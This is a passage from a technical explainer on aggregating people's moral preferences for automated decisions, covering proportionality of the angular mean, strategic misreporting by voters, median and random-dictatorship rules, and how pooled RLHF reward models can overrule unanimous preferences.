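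The defence fails when the groups are exactly opposed. Suppose the majority's weights are (1, 0) and the minority's are (−1, 0), so nobody cares about waiting time. The angular mean lies 54 degrees from the majority, at either (0.59, 0.81) or (0.59, −0.81). Both minimise the squared angles, so an arbitrary tie-break chooses between them. The minority gets its 30 percent only because the rule gives a large weight to a feature nobody cares about. If two patients are the same age, all voters are indifferent, but the rule may consistently choose the one who has waited less. A lottery that followed the majority in 70 percent of cases and the minority in the rest would divide the decisions just as proportionally, without systematically disfavouring patients who have waited longer.

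### The theorem for any number of groups

For more than two groups, Baharav and colleagues use a condition called individual proportionality. A group here consists of voters with exactly the same weight vector. A group that forms a given share of the voters must agree with at least that share of the rule's pairwise rankings, on average over many sets of alternatives. A group's score is the share of pairs on which it agrees with the rule, divided by its share of the voters. The rule's score is the lowest score among the groups, and the condition holds if that score is at least 1.

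No rule can guarantee every group a score above 1. If two groups of equal size are exactly opposed, a rule can only agree with one of them on each pair of alternatives, so it can't agree with both on more than half of the pairs. The ordinary mean guarantees nothing, because a minority that is exactly opposed to the majority scores 0. The main theorem is that the angular mean guarantees every group a score of at least 1 if the alternatives come from a spherically symmetric distribution.

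By the agreement formula, a group with a share α of the voters agrees with the collective rule on at least that share of pairs if its weight vector is at most (1 − α) × 180 degrees from the collective one. For a group of 30 percent, the limit is 126 degrees. The proof must show that the angular mean is within this limit of every group's vector, however the other voters are spread out.

Suppose, for contradiction, that the angular mean is 150 degrees from a group of 30 percent. The group's vector and the angular mean lie on a circle around the centre of the sphere. If the collective vector starts at the angular mean and moves along this circle away from the group by 2 × 0.3 × 180 = 108 degrees, it passes the point opposite the group and ends up 360 − 150 − 108 = 102 degrees from the group on the other side. The collective vector is now closer to the group, so the group's squared angle has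 fallen.

The other voters' squared angles could rise, but two facts limit the increase. First, the angular mean is a minimum, so a very small step in any direction must leave the average squared angle unchanged. The group's pull towards itself therefore exactly balances the pull of everyone else, which means that the first part of the move brings the others closer on average. Second, a theorem by the geometer Victor Toponogov implies that distances on a sphere grow no faster than they would on a flat surface with the same starting point and directions. If l is the starting distance from the group and s is the length of the move, both in degrees, the average squared angle changes by at most

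s² + 720α(180 − s − l).

With s = 108, α = 0.3 and l = 150, the expression equals −5,184, so the new position is better than the angular mean, which contradicts the mean's definition. The limit comes from l = 126, where the expression is zero. Baharav and colleagues write that the case of two features was already known, and that they know of no earlier proof for more than two.

No formula gives the angular mean of many voters, so software has to search for it step by step. Unlike the log-likelihood in the learning step of the 2018 system, the average squared angle can have several low points, and the search may stop at the wrong one. Starting from the ordinary mean usually avoids this. Small errors also do little harm, because if the search ends 10 degrees from the true angular mean, no group loses agreement on more than 10/180 of all pairs, or about 6 percent.

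### Credit for pairs that nobody disputes

Feffer and colleagues counted only contested pairs, but individual proportionality also counts pairs on which the groups agree. The table compares the two measures for the kidney example, with groups of 70 and 30 percent that are 120 degrees apart.

| Rule | Contested pairs the minority wins | All pairs on which the minority agrees | Minority's score |
|---|---|---|---|
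| Majority decides alone | 0% | 33% | 1.1 |
| Ordinary mean | 21% | 47% | 1.6 |
| Angular mean | 30% | 53% | 1.8 |

All three rules satisfy individual proportionality here, even the ordinary mean, which gives the minority less than its share of contested pairs. A rule that ignored the minority would also pass, because the two groups agree on a third of all pairs and the minority is entitled to only 30 percent. The ordinary mean fails only when the angle is above about 146 degrees.

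In an appendix, Baharav and colleagues call this agreement a "free 'win'" for any reasonable rule. They simulated two groups with the majority at 51 to 95 percent, and every rule they tested gave both groups more than their entitlement at angles of up to 90 degrees. By the agreement formula, groups at such angles agree on at least half of all pairs, which is already more than a minority's share. The appendix therefore adds a measure for two groups that counts only contested pairs. By that measure, the angular mean scores exactly 1 for both groups at 120 degrees, and the ordinary mean scores 0.7 for the minority. The main theorem gives no such guarantee for contested pairs when there are three or more groups.

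### When cases differ mostly in one respect

The theorem also assumes spherical symmetry. Suppose the hospital compares only patients who have waited equally long, so that pairs differ only in youth. The 70 percent prefer the younger patient and the 30 percent prefer the older one, so the two groups disagree about every pair. The angular mean gives youth a weight of 0.81 and always chooses the younger patient. The minority agrees with none of the decisions, although the theorem would guarantee it agreement with at least 30 percent of them if the patients were spread symmetrically.

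Some Moral Machine dilemmas have this form. Baharav and colleagues consider spherical symmetry natural in many practical settings, such as when independent features are expressed as population percentiles. That example is not exactly spherically symmetric, because percentiles spread alternatives evenly over a square or a cube, which looks different after a rotation. With two features the error is small, since the rarest direction of the difference between two alternatives is only about 7 percent less common than the most common one.

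Large differences in scale matter more. If the hospital records waiting time in years instead of decades, each voter's weight for one unit of waiting time becomes a tenth as large. The voters' opinions haven't changed, but the angles between their weight vectors have, so the angular mean may lead to different decisions. The plain average of raw weights still leads to the same decisions, because its weight for waiting time also becomes a tenth as large. A designer who can forecast which cases will come up can rescale and combine the features so that differences between alternatives are about equally large in every direction, but the guarantee then depends on that forecast.

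Baharav and colleagues tested this weakness by drawing alternatives from distributions squeezed more and more towards a single axis. They report that, with real voters' weights, the angular mean's proportionality held up under substantial departures from symmetry. The guarantee must still fail if the squeezing goes far enough, as the example of patients with equal waiting times shows.

### Fairness within a single ranking

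A minority might want its share in each ranking, not only on average over many. Baharav and colleagues call a set of alternatives ranked together a batch. Their stricter measure is the score of the worst-off group in each batch, averaged over all batches. They prove that no fixed weight vector can guarantee a score of 1 on this measure.

Suppose each batch has three patients and a third of the voters are exactly opposed to the rest. A batch has three pairs, so the minority is entitled to one and the majority to two. If one group gets more than its entitlement, the other gets less, so the worst-off group scores at most 1 in any batch. It scores 0 when the three patients lie almost on a straight line, for example because they differ much more in age than in anything else. A weighted sum must then rank them in order along that line, in one direction or the other, so one group agrees with all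 three pairs and the other with none. Such batches sometimes occur, so the average score is below 1.

The difference between the two measures shrinks as batches grow. For groups of 70 and 30 percent, the proof limits it to about 0.88 with ten alternatives per batch and 0.28 with a hundred. The limit is much weaker with many small groups. With 137 equal groups, it would fall below 1 only in batches of more than 90,000 alternatives. In the tests on real data, the differences were much smaller than these limits.

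The impossibility applies only to fixed weights. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025) introduces Proportional Sequential Borda, a voting rule that builds a new ranking for every batch. It places the Borda winner first, then reduces each voter's weight in proportion to how much that voter contributed to the winner's points. It repeats this with the remaining alternatives until the ranking is complete.

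Suppose that 70 percent of voters rank four patients a, b, c, d and 30 percent rank them d, c, b, a. For illustration, let each round use up voting weight in proportion to the number of pairs it settles. Patient a wins the first round and goes to the top, which settles three of the six pairs and so uses up half the weight. The minority gave a no points, so all of this weight comes from the majority, which falls from 0.7 to 0.2. In the second round, d has 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points, c has 0.5 and b has 0.4, so d is next. This uses up the minority's remaining weight, and the majority then places b above c.

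The final ranking is a, d, b, c. The majority agrees with four of the six pairs and the minority with two. An ordinary Borda count would rank the patients a, b, c, d, and the minority would agree with none of the pairs. Proportional Sequential Borda guarantees that, in every batch, each voter type agrees with a number of pairs proportional to its share of the voters, rounded down.

Rounding down matters when there are few alternatives. With only two, there is one pair, and 30 percent of one pair rounds down to zero, so the rule follows the majority. It does so every time because it starts again with full weights in each batch. A car that repeatedly chose between two outcomes this way would never side with the minority. With four alternatives the minority does better, but first place goes to the majority's favourite, and only first place matters if there is one kidney to allocate. The rule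 suits decisions that use a whole ranking, such as the list of twelve organisations that the food donation system showed its dispatcher.

Individual proportionality also protects only voters who agree exactly. If a 30 percent minority consists of a million people with similar but slightly different weights, each person counts as a separate type with a tiny entitlement, and the condition guarantees the minority as a whole almost nothing. Lederer's more complicated variant, the Flow-adjusting Borda rule, satisfies a stronger condition that applies to arbitrary groups of rankings.

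### Tests on real voters' weights

Baharav and colleagues compared five rules on weight vectors learned from real answers: the ordinary mean, the angular mean, the Borda count, Proportional Sequential Borda and the geometric median. The geometric median minimises the average unsquared straight-line distance to the voters' vectors. With two groups, it always equals the majority's own vector.

The three main datasets contain 137 voters from the Moral Machine, 404 people who judged kidney patients, and 19 participants in the food donation project. Each voter counts equally. The alternatives were points drawn at random from a sphere, in batches of ten, rather than real dilemmas. Because a random point can represent an impossible outcome, such as one that kills −0.5 dogs, the results describe how the rules treat these voters in an idealised setting.

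On the full data, the five rules were nearly indistinguishable. The Moral Machine voters' vectors are close together, with an average angle of 21 degrees, and their ordinary mean and angular mean differ by only 0.03 degrees. The kidney and food voters disagree more, with average angles of 57 and 62 degrees, but their two means are still only about 1 degree apart. These angles suggest that the problem identified in 2023 is mild at ordinary levels of disagreement. In the table for two groups, a 30 percent minority at 60 degrees still wins 28 percent of contested pairs.

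To create stronger disagreement, the researchers kept only two features in each dataset, choosing the pair that made the angles between voters vary the most. For the Moral Machine, these were the numbers of large women and male executives; for the kidney data, past alcoholism and criminal record; and for the food data, the time since the last donation and the total number of donations. The average angle in the Moral Machine data rose to 80 degrees, and some voters were exactly opposed. The table gives the long-run scores, where 1 means the worst-off voter agrees with exactly a proportional share of pairs.

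| Rule, on data with two features | Moral Machine (137 voters) | Kidney patients (404 voters) | Food donations (19 voters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Geometric median | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Angular mean | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Borda count | 4.5 | 11 | 1.7 |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 30 | 76 | 5.7 |

The angular mean always passed, as the theorem guarantees, and the ordinary mean failed on two of the three datasets. But the worst-off kidney voter did better under another fixed weight vector, the geometric median, than under the angular mean. On the stricter measure for single batches, the angular mean scored between 1.0 and 2.6 and barely passed on the Moral Machine data.

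The researchers also selected small samples in which the angles varied even more, which typically means a few clusters of voters far apart. The scores of the angular mean and Proportional Sequential Borda rose roughly in proportion to the number of voters in a sample, while the scores of the other three rules stayed near 1 and often fell below it. Each voter's entitlement shrinks as voters are added, so a score that rises in proportion means the worst-off voter keeps agreeing with about the same share of pairs. Under the other rules, that share shrinks towards zero. This is the clearest evidence for the angular mean, though it comes from samples chosen for extreme disagreement.

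In another check, the voters had unequal weights, drawn at random once for each dataset. Baharav and colleagues write that their conclusions carried over and that the ordinary mean still fell below 1 on the Moral Machine data with two features. But in their table, the ordinary mean's long-run score on that data is 2.4, compared with 1.5 for the angular mean. The angular mean was ahead on single batches, by 1.1 to 0.7. The advantage on this dataset therefore depends partly on how much each voter counts.

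### What a score of 1 means for 137 countries

The same appendix confirms that the 137 Moral Machine voters are countries, each with one weight vector fitted to its inhabitants' pooled answers. Since all countries count equally in the main test, someone from a small country has far more influence on the result than someone from a large one.

Each country is entitled to agree with 1/137 of the pairs, or 0.7 percent. The angular mean's score of 1.9 means that the worst-off country agreed with about 1.4 percent of the rankings produced, compared with 0.3 percent under the ordinary mean, so it disagreed with almost all of them under both rules. The Borda count's score corresponds to 3 percent, and Proportional Sequential Borda's to 22 percent.

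A random ranking would do better than any of them. On average, it agrees with each voter on half of all pairs, which gives it a score of 68.5 with 137 voters, 202 with 404 and 9.5 with 19. But a random ranking also overrules preferences that everyone shares, so a high score on this measure is clearly not enough to make a rule good. A score of 1 is very easy to reach when each voter is a separate group, and harder when there are only a few large groups, as in the model that Feffer and colleagues used.

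The same conversion applies to the results on the full data. All five rules scored 111 on the Moral Machine data, so the worst-off country agreed with 81 percent of pairs. In the food data, the worst-off voter agreed with 58 percent. In the kidney data, the rules scored 132 to 135, so under every rule at least one person agreed with only a third of the pairs.

Using only two features may also exaggerate how much countries disagree. No two countries' full weight vectors are more than 54 degrees apart, so if two countries are exactly opposed on large women and male executives, at least one of them must give these characters little weight compared with the other features. Removing the other features and scaling the remaining weights up to length 1 makes a weak preference look like a strong one.

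Pooling responses by country hides disagreement within each country. Suppose that in every country 70 percent of people would save the young and 30 percent would save the old, with equally strong and exactly opposed preferences. All 137 pooled vectors would then be identical, the angle between any two countries would be zero, and every rule would get a perfect score. But the 30 percent who would save the old would lose every contested decision. The small angles in the Moral Machine data therefore don't show that averaging treated the 1.3 million visitors fairly.

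To find out, someone would have to measure the angles between individual visitors' weights. If each visitor's weights came from a single session, random errors would make visitors seem to disagree more than they do. The shrinkage Kim and colleagues used would reduce these errors but also make minorities seem closer to the majority than they are.

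## What happens when people answer strategically

A minority's share of contested pairs under averaging is modest even when everyone answers truthfully. But people who know that their answers will set the decision rule may get more of what they want by misreporting. An aggregation method is strategyproof if no voter can gain by misreporting. Averaging weights is not strategyproof, and Feffer and colleagues showed that when both groups misreport, the minority can lose even the modest share it had under truthful answers.

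### Why an average rewards exaggeration

Suppose again that a hospital chooses between kidney patients by youth and waiting time, and that 70 percent of voters care only about youth, with weights (1, 0). This time the other 30 percent also favour young patients but care more about waiting time, with weights (0.5, 0.87). The two groups' weight vectors are 60 degrees apart, and the minority wins 28 percent of contested pairs if everyone answers truthfully.

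The average can be drawn on paper using an arrow for each group, with its length proportional to the group's share of the voters. The majority's arrow runs 70 millimetres to the right. From its tip, the minority's arrow runs 30 millimetres at 60 degrees above the horizontal. A straight line from the start of the majority's arrow to the tip of the minority's points in the direction of the average, 17 degrees above the horizontal.

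If the minority reports different weights, its arrow rotates without changing length, so the tip traces a circle. The line to the tip is steepest, at 25.4 degrees, when it is tangent to the circle. To reach that angle, the minority must report (−0.43, 0.90), as if it preferred older patients. This false report brings the average closer to the minority's true weights and raises its share of contested pairs from 28 to 42 percent.

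The angular mean is even more vulnerable to strategic answers. If the majority answers truthfully, a minority that reports almost the opposite of the majority's weights can rotate the angular mean by nearly 54 degrees and win about 90 percent of contested pairs.

### The game between two groups

Feffer and colleagues treat the vote as a game between two players, one for each group. Each player reports a weight vector of length 1, which may differ from its true weights, and the system averages the two reports in proportion to the groups' sizes. Each player wants as many decisions as possible to match its true preferences. If the alternatives are spread symmetrically in all directions, this means minimizing the angle between the average and its true weights.

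The majority can always get exactly what it wants, whatever the minority reports. In the drawing, it wants a horizontal line. The minority's arrow can raise the end of the line by at most 30 millimetres, and the majority can cancel this by tilting its own, longer arrow down. If the minority is truthful, its arrow rises by 26 millimetres, so the majority tilts its arrow down by 22 degrees. The majority then reports (0.93, −0.37), as if a long wait counted against a patient, although it doesn't care about waiting. The average has the direction (1, 0), so the minority has no effect on the direction.

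An equilibrium is a pair of reports that neither group would gain by changing on its own. In any equilibrium, the average must match the majority's true weights, because otherwise the majority would change its report. The minority's report must also be at right angles to the average, which turns the average as far as the minority can. In the example, the minority reports (0, 1) and the majority reports (0.90, −0.43). Both groups misreport their weights, and the majority wins every contested pair, as it would if the minority had no votes.

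An equilibrium does not always exist. For a minority with a share α of the voters, the angle between the groups' true weights must be less than

180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)).

The arcsine is the largest angle by which the minority can turn the average away from the majority's report.

| Minority's share | Largest turn | An equilibrium exists below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6° | 174° |
| 30% | 25° | 155° |
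| 40% | 42° | 138° |
| 49% | 74° | 106° |

Suppose a 30 percent minority has weights 170 degrees from the majority's. To cancel the minority's pull on the result, the majority reports weights 25 degrees farther from the minority's. The minority's true weights are now 195 degrees from the majority's report in one direction but only 165 degrees in the other, so the minority does better by pulling the result in the other direction. The majority then has to shift its report the other way too, and the minority switches again. If the majority stayed truthful, it would limit the minority to winning 15 percent of contested pairs, compared with 4 percent when both groups are truthful.

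### From reported weights to real answers

This game treats each group as a single player, but in practice individuals answer. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members don't need to coordinate if they know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups, because whatever helps the group helps each member. This explains how a member would want to lie, but not why they would make the effort. With 1.3 million voters split as in the example, one minority member who misreports perfectly changes about one decision in ten million, though an organised campaign could change far more.

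The game also differs from the 2018 system in how long the reports are and how voters make them. Feffer and colleagues did not model these differences, so their effects can only be inferred from the system's design.

The 2018 system does not scale weight vectors to equal length. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that a single voter who can report a vector of any length can move an average anywhere. If a million voters report (1, 0) and one reports (0, 1,000,000), the average points halfway between the two. Two groups with this freedom would never reach an equilibrium unless they already agreed, because each could always respond to the other with a longer vector that moved the average exactly where it wanted.

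However, a visitor to the Moral Machine can't type in a large number. A strategic visitor would get a long weight vector by answering consistently, but so would most honest visitors, since some weight vector probably fits all 13 of their answers. A limit on the size of each voter's weights, such as the one Wang and colleagues introduced for privacy, would bring the system closer to the game in which all voters' vectors have equal length.

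Visitors have less control over the direction of their vectors. Thirteen choices between two outcomes allow only 8,192 patterns of answers, and a visitor would need to know the average to find the best one. But visitors can still exaggerate crudely without calculating anything. Suppose a visitor wants to protect pedestrians somewhat more than passengers, but would still save five passengers rather than one pedestrian. If this visitor chooses the pedestrians every time, their vector gives more weight to being a pedestrian relative to the number of deaths, and the average shifts the same way.

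All this shows what voters could gain by answering strategically, but not that anyone has done so. Moral Machine visitors had little reason to lie, since they could hardly have known that their answers would become votes. Strange answers are weak evidence of strategy, because people also answer inconsistently when they have no settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in data for training language models. The temptation to lie is probably greater in a system like the one at 412 Food Rescue, where the 23 voters knew what their answers were for and some worked for organisations that receive the food.

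### Medians instead of averages

A common remedy for exaggeration is to take the median answer. Suppose three voters think a gallon of gasoline is as bad as 1, 2 and 3 bags of trash, respectively, so the median is 2. The voter who said 1 would like a lower figure, but saying 0 would leave the median at 2, and saying more than 2 would raise it. That voter also can't gain by colluding with the one who said 3, because they want to move the median in opposite directions.

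*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes a larger family of strategyproof rules for choosing a single number, which the economist Hervé Moulin identified in 1980. These rules add fixed votes to the voters' own before taking the median. A designer could use them to require more than a simple majority. For example, if 101 people voted on the weight for gender and the designer added 50 fixed votes of zero, gender would count only if at least 76 people wanted it to count in the same direction.

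Several numbers are harder to aggregate than one. Separate medians for each pair of activities can contradict one another, as they did for forest, gasoline and trash. Conitzer and colleagues (2016) therefore choose the consistent set of tradeoffs closest to the votes, measuring distance as the total difference between the logarithms of the numbers. Using logarithms makes the result independent of the units. With ordinary differences, measuring forest in smaller units changed the value of a gallon of gasoline from 1.5 bags of trash to 2.

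With two activities, this rule picks the median and is strategyproof under the usual assumption that voters prefer results closer to their own number. Conitzer and colleagues list voters' incentives to misreport among their open questions, so their paper offers no such guarantee for three or more activities. Feffer and colleagues cite it as a strategyproof method without limiting the claim to two activities.

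For weight vectors, the simplest version is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each weight separately. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite earlier proofs that it is strategyproof, though a group of voters can still gain by colluding. In two dimensions, the generalised versions of this median are the only strategyproof rules that treat voters equally and whose output never jumps when a report changes slightly.

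These proofs assume that voters want the result to be close to their own vector. But in a moral vote, only the direction of the result matters, because doubling all the weights changes no decision. Suppose three voters give youth and waiting time the weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, 2). The medians are 2 and 1, so youth counts twice as much as waiting time. If the first voter reports (1, 2) instead, the medians become 2 and 2, and the rule ranks all patients as that voter does. Voters can therefore still gain by exaggerating when vectors differ in length.

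The coordinate-wise median can also produce a rule that suits nobody. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of three voters who report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that all three medians are zero. If these numbers were moral weights, the machine would be indifferent between all alternatives, although every voter cares about something. When there are only two groups, each median is the value the majority reports, so the majority wins every contested pair. Feffer and colleagues suggest that this may be worse than averaging, because it happens even if everyone is truthful.

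The geometric median likewise follows the majority when there are only two groups, but it protects better against extreme reports. Each voter in effect pulls on the result with the same force, however far away their report is. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) notes that moving a report directly away from the geometric median therefore leaves the median unchanged. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that a colluding minority of voters cannot move it wherever they like. This would also limit the damage from someone who answered many times under different names.

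Under the geometric median, a voter can still gain by reporting a position that pulls the result in a different direction than their true position would. In one example with three voters, misreporting brings the result about 13 percent closer to a voter's ideal, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such gains have no general upper limit. The gains are largest when the other voters disagree mainly about one question. The geometric median then moves easily on that question and hardly at all on the others, so a voter gains by exaggerating on the disputed question and neglecting the rest. If everyone does this, the reports become more polarised than voters' actual opinions, which increases the gain from exaggerating.

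In a very large electorate with smoothly spread opinions, the gain does have a limit, which depends on this imbalance. If moving the median takes four times as much force in one direction as in the other, misreporting can shrink the distance between the median and a voter's ideal by a factor of at most 1.25. If it takes a hundred times as much, the factor is about 5. But a single voter among a million can move the median only a tiny distance, so only someone who already has almost exactly what they want could gain by such a factor.

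### Separate ballots and random voters

The visitor who always chooses the pedestrians doesn't want a car to follow that rule. The false answers help this visitor because combining them with other people's weights makes the resulting rule less extreme. If each voter's model is instead used to determine that voter's ballot on each dilemma, this visitor's ballot will favor killing five passengers to save one pedestrian, which the visitor opposes.

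Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that voting on each dilemma is strategyproof if there are two alternatives, each ballot records only which one the voter prefers, and added support never hurts an alternative. A voter's report then affects only which side they are counted on in each dilemma, and their true side is always the best one. This assumes that the models represent the voters correctly. Someone whose reasoning doesn't fit a weighted sum might still give a false answer to make their model vote more as they would. However, if a simple majority decides each dilemma, the minority again wins no contested pairs.

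This protection does not extend to three or more alternatives. In the election with 19 voters, Couple won the Borda count with 21 points and Athlete had 20. Four voters ranked Wall first, Athlete second and Couple last. If two of them had ranked Athlete above Wall, Athlete would have won 22 to 21, which they prefer to a win for Couple. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that other rules have the same problem. If a voting rule without randomness accepts all rankings and allows at least three different winners, then either some voter can sometimes gain by lying or the same voter always decides the winner.

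Random dictatorship, in which one randomly drawn voter decides, avoids the theorem. Nobody gains by lying, because a voter's report matters only if that voter is drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome. A minority of 30 percent wins 30 percent of contested pairs on average, however far apart the groups' views are. Feffer and colleagues write that random dictatorship solves all the problems they found with averaging, but they also cite economists who thought it left too much to chance and was unsuitable for momentous decisions.

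The system could draw a new voter for each decision, so that no extremist controls every car. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that voters fare equally well on average whether the system does this or draws one voter for all decisions. They also prove that a single weight vector can replace the lottery if the machine chooses at random with probabilities based on the scores. Each voter's average outcome then matches the lottery's, exactly or as closely as desired, although the odds in a particular dilemma may differ.

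Random dictatorship can miss good compromises. Suppose each of 100 voters has a different favourite option, worth 1 to that voter and nothing to anyone else, while another option is worth 0.99 to everybody. Random dictatorship always picks somebody's favourite, for a total value of 1 instead of 99. It also does not average out errors in the fitted weights, because the car would follow a single visitor's model.

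### Learning from strategic answers

Recent work on this problem mostly concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who answer a fixed list of comparisons as if they had weights other than their own.

One of their examples, restated in terms of food donations, has one voter who cares only about short trips and another who cares only about poverty. Recipient a scores ½ on both features, while recipient b scores ¾ on short trips and 0 on poverty. The voters' true weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), add up to (1, 1), so a wins by 1 to ¾. If the voter who wants short trips pretends to oppose helping the poor and reports (1, −1), the sum becomes (1, 0), and b wins by ¾ to ½. In the worst case, one voter who misreports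 like this can reduce total welfare from nearly the maximum to almost nothing.

Preventing strategic answers completely can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k voters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It fits each voter's weights, takes the median of each weight across voters, and allows for uncertainty by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. The most a voter can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n is the number of answers per voter.

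This result requires that the system can adjust the average amount of each feature independently of the others. Each median then determines only whether more of a feature is good or bad, which is a choice between two options. When a hospital chooses between two patients, the condition holds only if the patients in each pair differ in a single feature, which excludes the trade-offs between features that make such decisions hard.

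The method also needs many answers from each voter. The limit on lost welfare includes a term that grows with k√(d/n). With the food donation system's 23 voters (k) and seven features (d), and ignoring constants, this term falls below 1 only if each voter answers more than about 3,700 comparisons (n). The actual voters answered about 100 each, which is too few for the guarantee to mean much, though the method may do better in practice.

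A more common practice is to fit one model to everyone's pooled answers. People then have less room to exaggerate, because each answer counts once and nobody can report a longer vector. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the pooled model has the same average effects as a random dictatorship if people answer with perfect consistency, each person is equally likely to judge any comparison, and new cases resemble the old ones. Under these conditions, the pooled model is therefore strategyproof as long as it chooses at random between two options.

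If a system instead uses the learned scores to pick the best of many options, pooling people's answers can work like a Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a 2024 result that people can then gain by misreporting their judgments, as two voters could by moving Athlete above Wall.

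## Learned voters that judge the answers of language models

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train language models to write answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers use their choices to fit a reward model, a neural network that scores any answer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to write answers with high scores. The score, or reward, corresponds to the mode utility in the 2018 system, and the usual model of people's choices is Bradley-Terry, as in the kidney study. But developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons, rather than a separate one for each voter.

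Pooling settles disagreements between people without anyone choosing a voting rule. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) remarks that AI developers usually combine conflicting preferences implicitly, if at all. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that the implicit rule is the Borda count if each answer's reward can be adjusted independently and people compare all pairs equally often, as in the kidney study. In the election with 19 voters, a pooled fit would put Couple first, although a majority prefers Athlete to each of the other two.

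A reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared, so it has to calculate rewards from features of the text instead of giving each answer a separate reward. This restriction can produce worse results than the Borda count.

### How a pooled fit can overrule every voter

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study a setting they call linear social choice. Each voter ranks the alternatives by a weighted sum of their features, and the collective ranking must also come from a weighted sum. For a language model, a neural network computes these features from the text as numbers. If training adjusts only the final weights applied to them, the reward is a weighted sum of the features.

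They proved that pooled fits can violate two conditions. The first, Pareto optimality, requires that if every voter prefers one alternative to another, the collective ranking does too. The second is pairwise-majority consistency, which the Borda count also fails. The proof covers the Bradley-Terry model and the other standard convex losses. A loss is the penalty that training assigns to a model for each comparison it gets wrong.

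Suppose someone asks a language model whether to forgive a friend, and there are four possible answers. Each has a score from 0 to 100 for detail and another for kindness. Two voters value detail and kindness equally. A third wants as little detail as possible and doesn't care about kindness.

| Answer | Detail | Kindness | First two voters' score | Third voter's score | Reward from the pooled fit |
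|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 150 | −100 | 1.045 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 100 | −50 | 0.576 |
| C | 49 | 52 | 101 | −49 | 0.571 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three voters prefer C to B. But if each voter compares every pair without error, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry weights are about 0.0094 for detail and 0.0022 for kindness, which give B a higher reward than C.

The voters disagree 2 to 1 about the other five pairs. B and C are in the middle of every ballot, so the best fit puts them roughly halfway between A and D. The detail scores of 100, about 50 and 0 already place them there, and a large weight on kindness would push B and C too close to A. The fit therefore gives kindness less than a quarter of the weight of detail, but C beats B only if kindness has at least half the weight of detail. The comparison of B and C has little effect on the fit because the two answers are so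 similar that the model gives each a nearly even chance of winning, whichever scores higher.

The error comes from fitting a single model to conflicting answers. If each answer had its own reward, the fit would follow the Borda count, which gives C 6 points and B 3. Averaging the voters' own weights, as in the 2018 system, also ranks C above B. The average weights are 1/3 for detail and 2/3 for kindness, so C scores 51 and B scores 50. Averaging weights always preserves a unanimous preference, because if every voter's weights score C above B, the average weights do too.

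Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the error as a trade-off between comparisons. When voters disagree, large rewards are penalized because they make some of the voters' answers look very improbable. Since this limits the size of the rewards, the fit gives priority to comparisons in common directions and between very different answers, and it can fail to match the voters on a small difference.

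Hollender and Kraiczy point out that unanimity is rare with many voters. They consider the problem more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and training data record which answer better follows each principle. But the problem can also arise with a very large majority. If 99 percent of people preferred C to B and the other comparisons stayed the same, the data would favour C slightly less than they do now, so B would still win.

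### Protecting unanimous preferences

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the pooled fit can still violate unanimity with more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and limited weights. Their counterexample for polynomials needs more alternatives as the degree rises, from 8 for degree two to 112 for degree ten. A model of a given size may therefore respect unanimity on a few answers but violate it on a larger set.

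Changing which answers are compared is more promising. A weighted sum fitted to the pooled data provably respects unanimity, even for answers outside the data, if the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. It may still contradict the majority. Developers can choose which pairs to show people, so they could try to approximate these conditions, though a real set of texts will not meet them exactly.

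Ge and colleagues changed the voting rule instead. They first proved that a rule whose collective ranking comes from a weighted sum must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference if it considers only which side has the majority. Such a rule can't distinguish 100 percent from 51. Their own rule, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, therefore treats unanimous preferences as fixed constraints. It fills the ranking from the top:

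1. Count how many others each alternative beats by a majority.
2. Take the alternative with the most victories, and check whether some weight vector puts it first while respecting every unanimous preference. If none does, try the alternative with the next most victories.
3. Keep that choice and fill second place in the same way, and so on down the ranking.

Each check is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. In the example, A has three victories, C two, B one and D none. Equal weights on detail and kindness produce this order, so the final ranking is A, C, B, D. The rule also satisfies pairwise-majority consistency whenever a weighted sum can produce the majority's ranking. The third voter gets their way only on C against B, where the others agree.

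*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) also uses linear programs, with unanimous and majority preferences as constraints on the rewards. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method first deletes some of them to break it. The paper proves that the method never deletes a unanimous preference, so the resulting rewards respect unanimity.

Weights that respect unanimity among the answers in the data may violate it for new answers, which a language model constantly writes. In the example, weights of 1 for detail and 0.6 for kindness also give the ranking A, C, B, D. But suppose a new answer has one point less detail than B and 1.5 points more kindness. All three voters would prefer it to B, but these weights would rank B higher. A designer can avoid this problem by keeping each voter's weights and averaging them.

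### Training losses for particular voting rules

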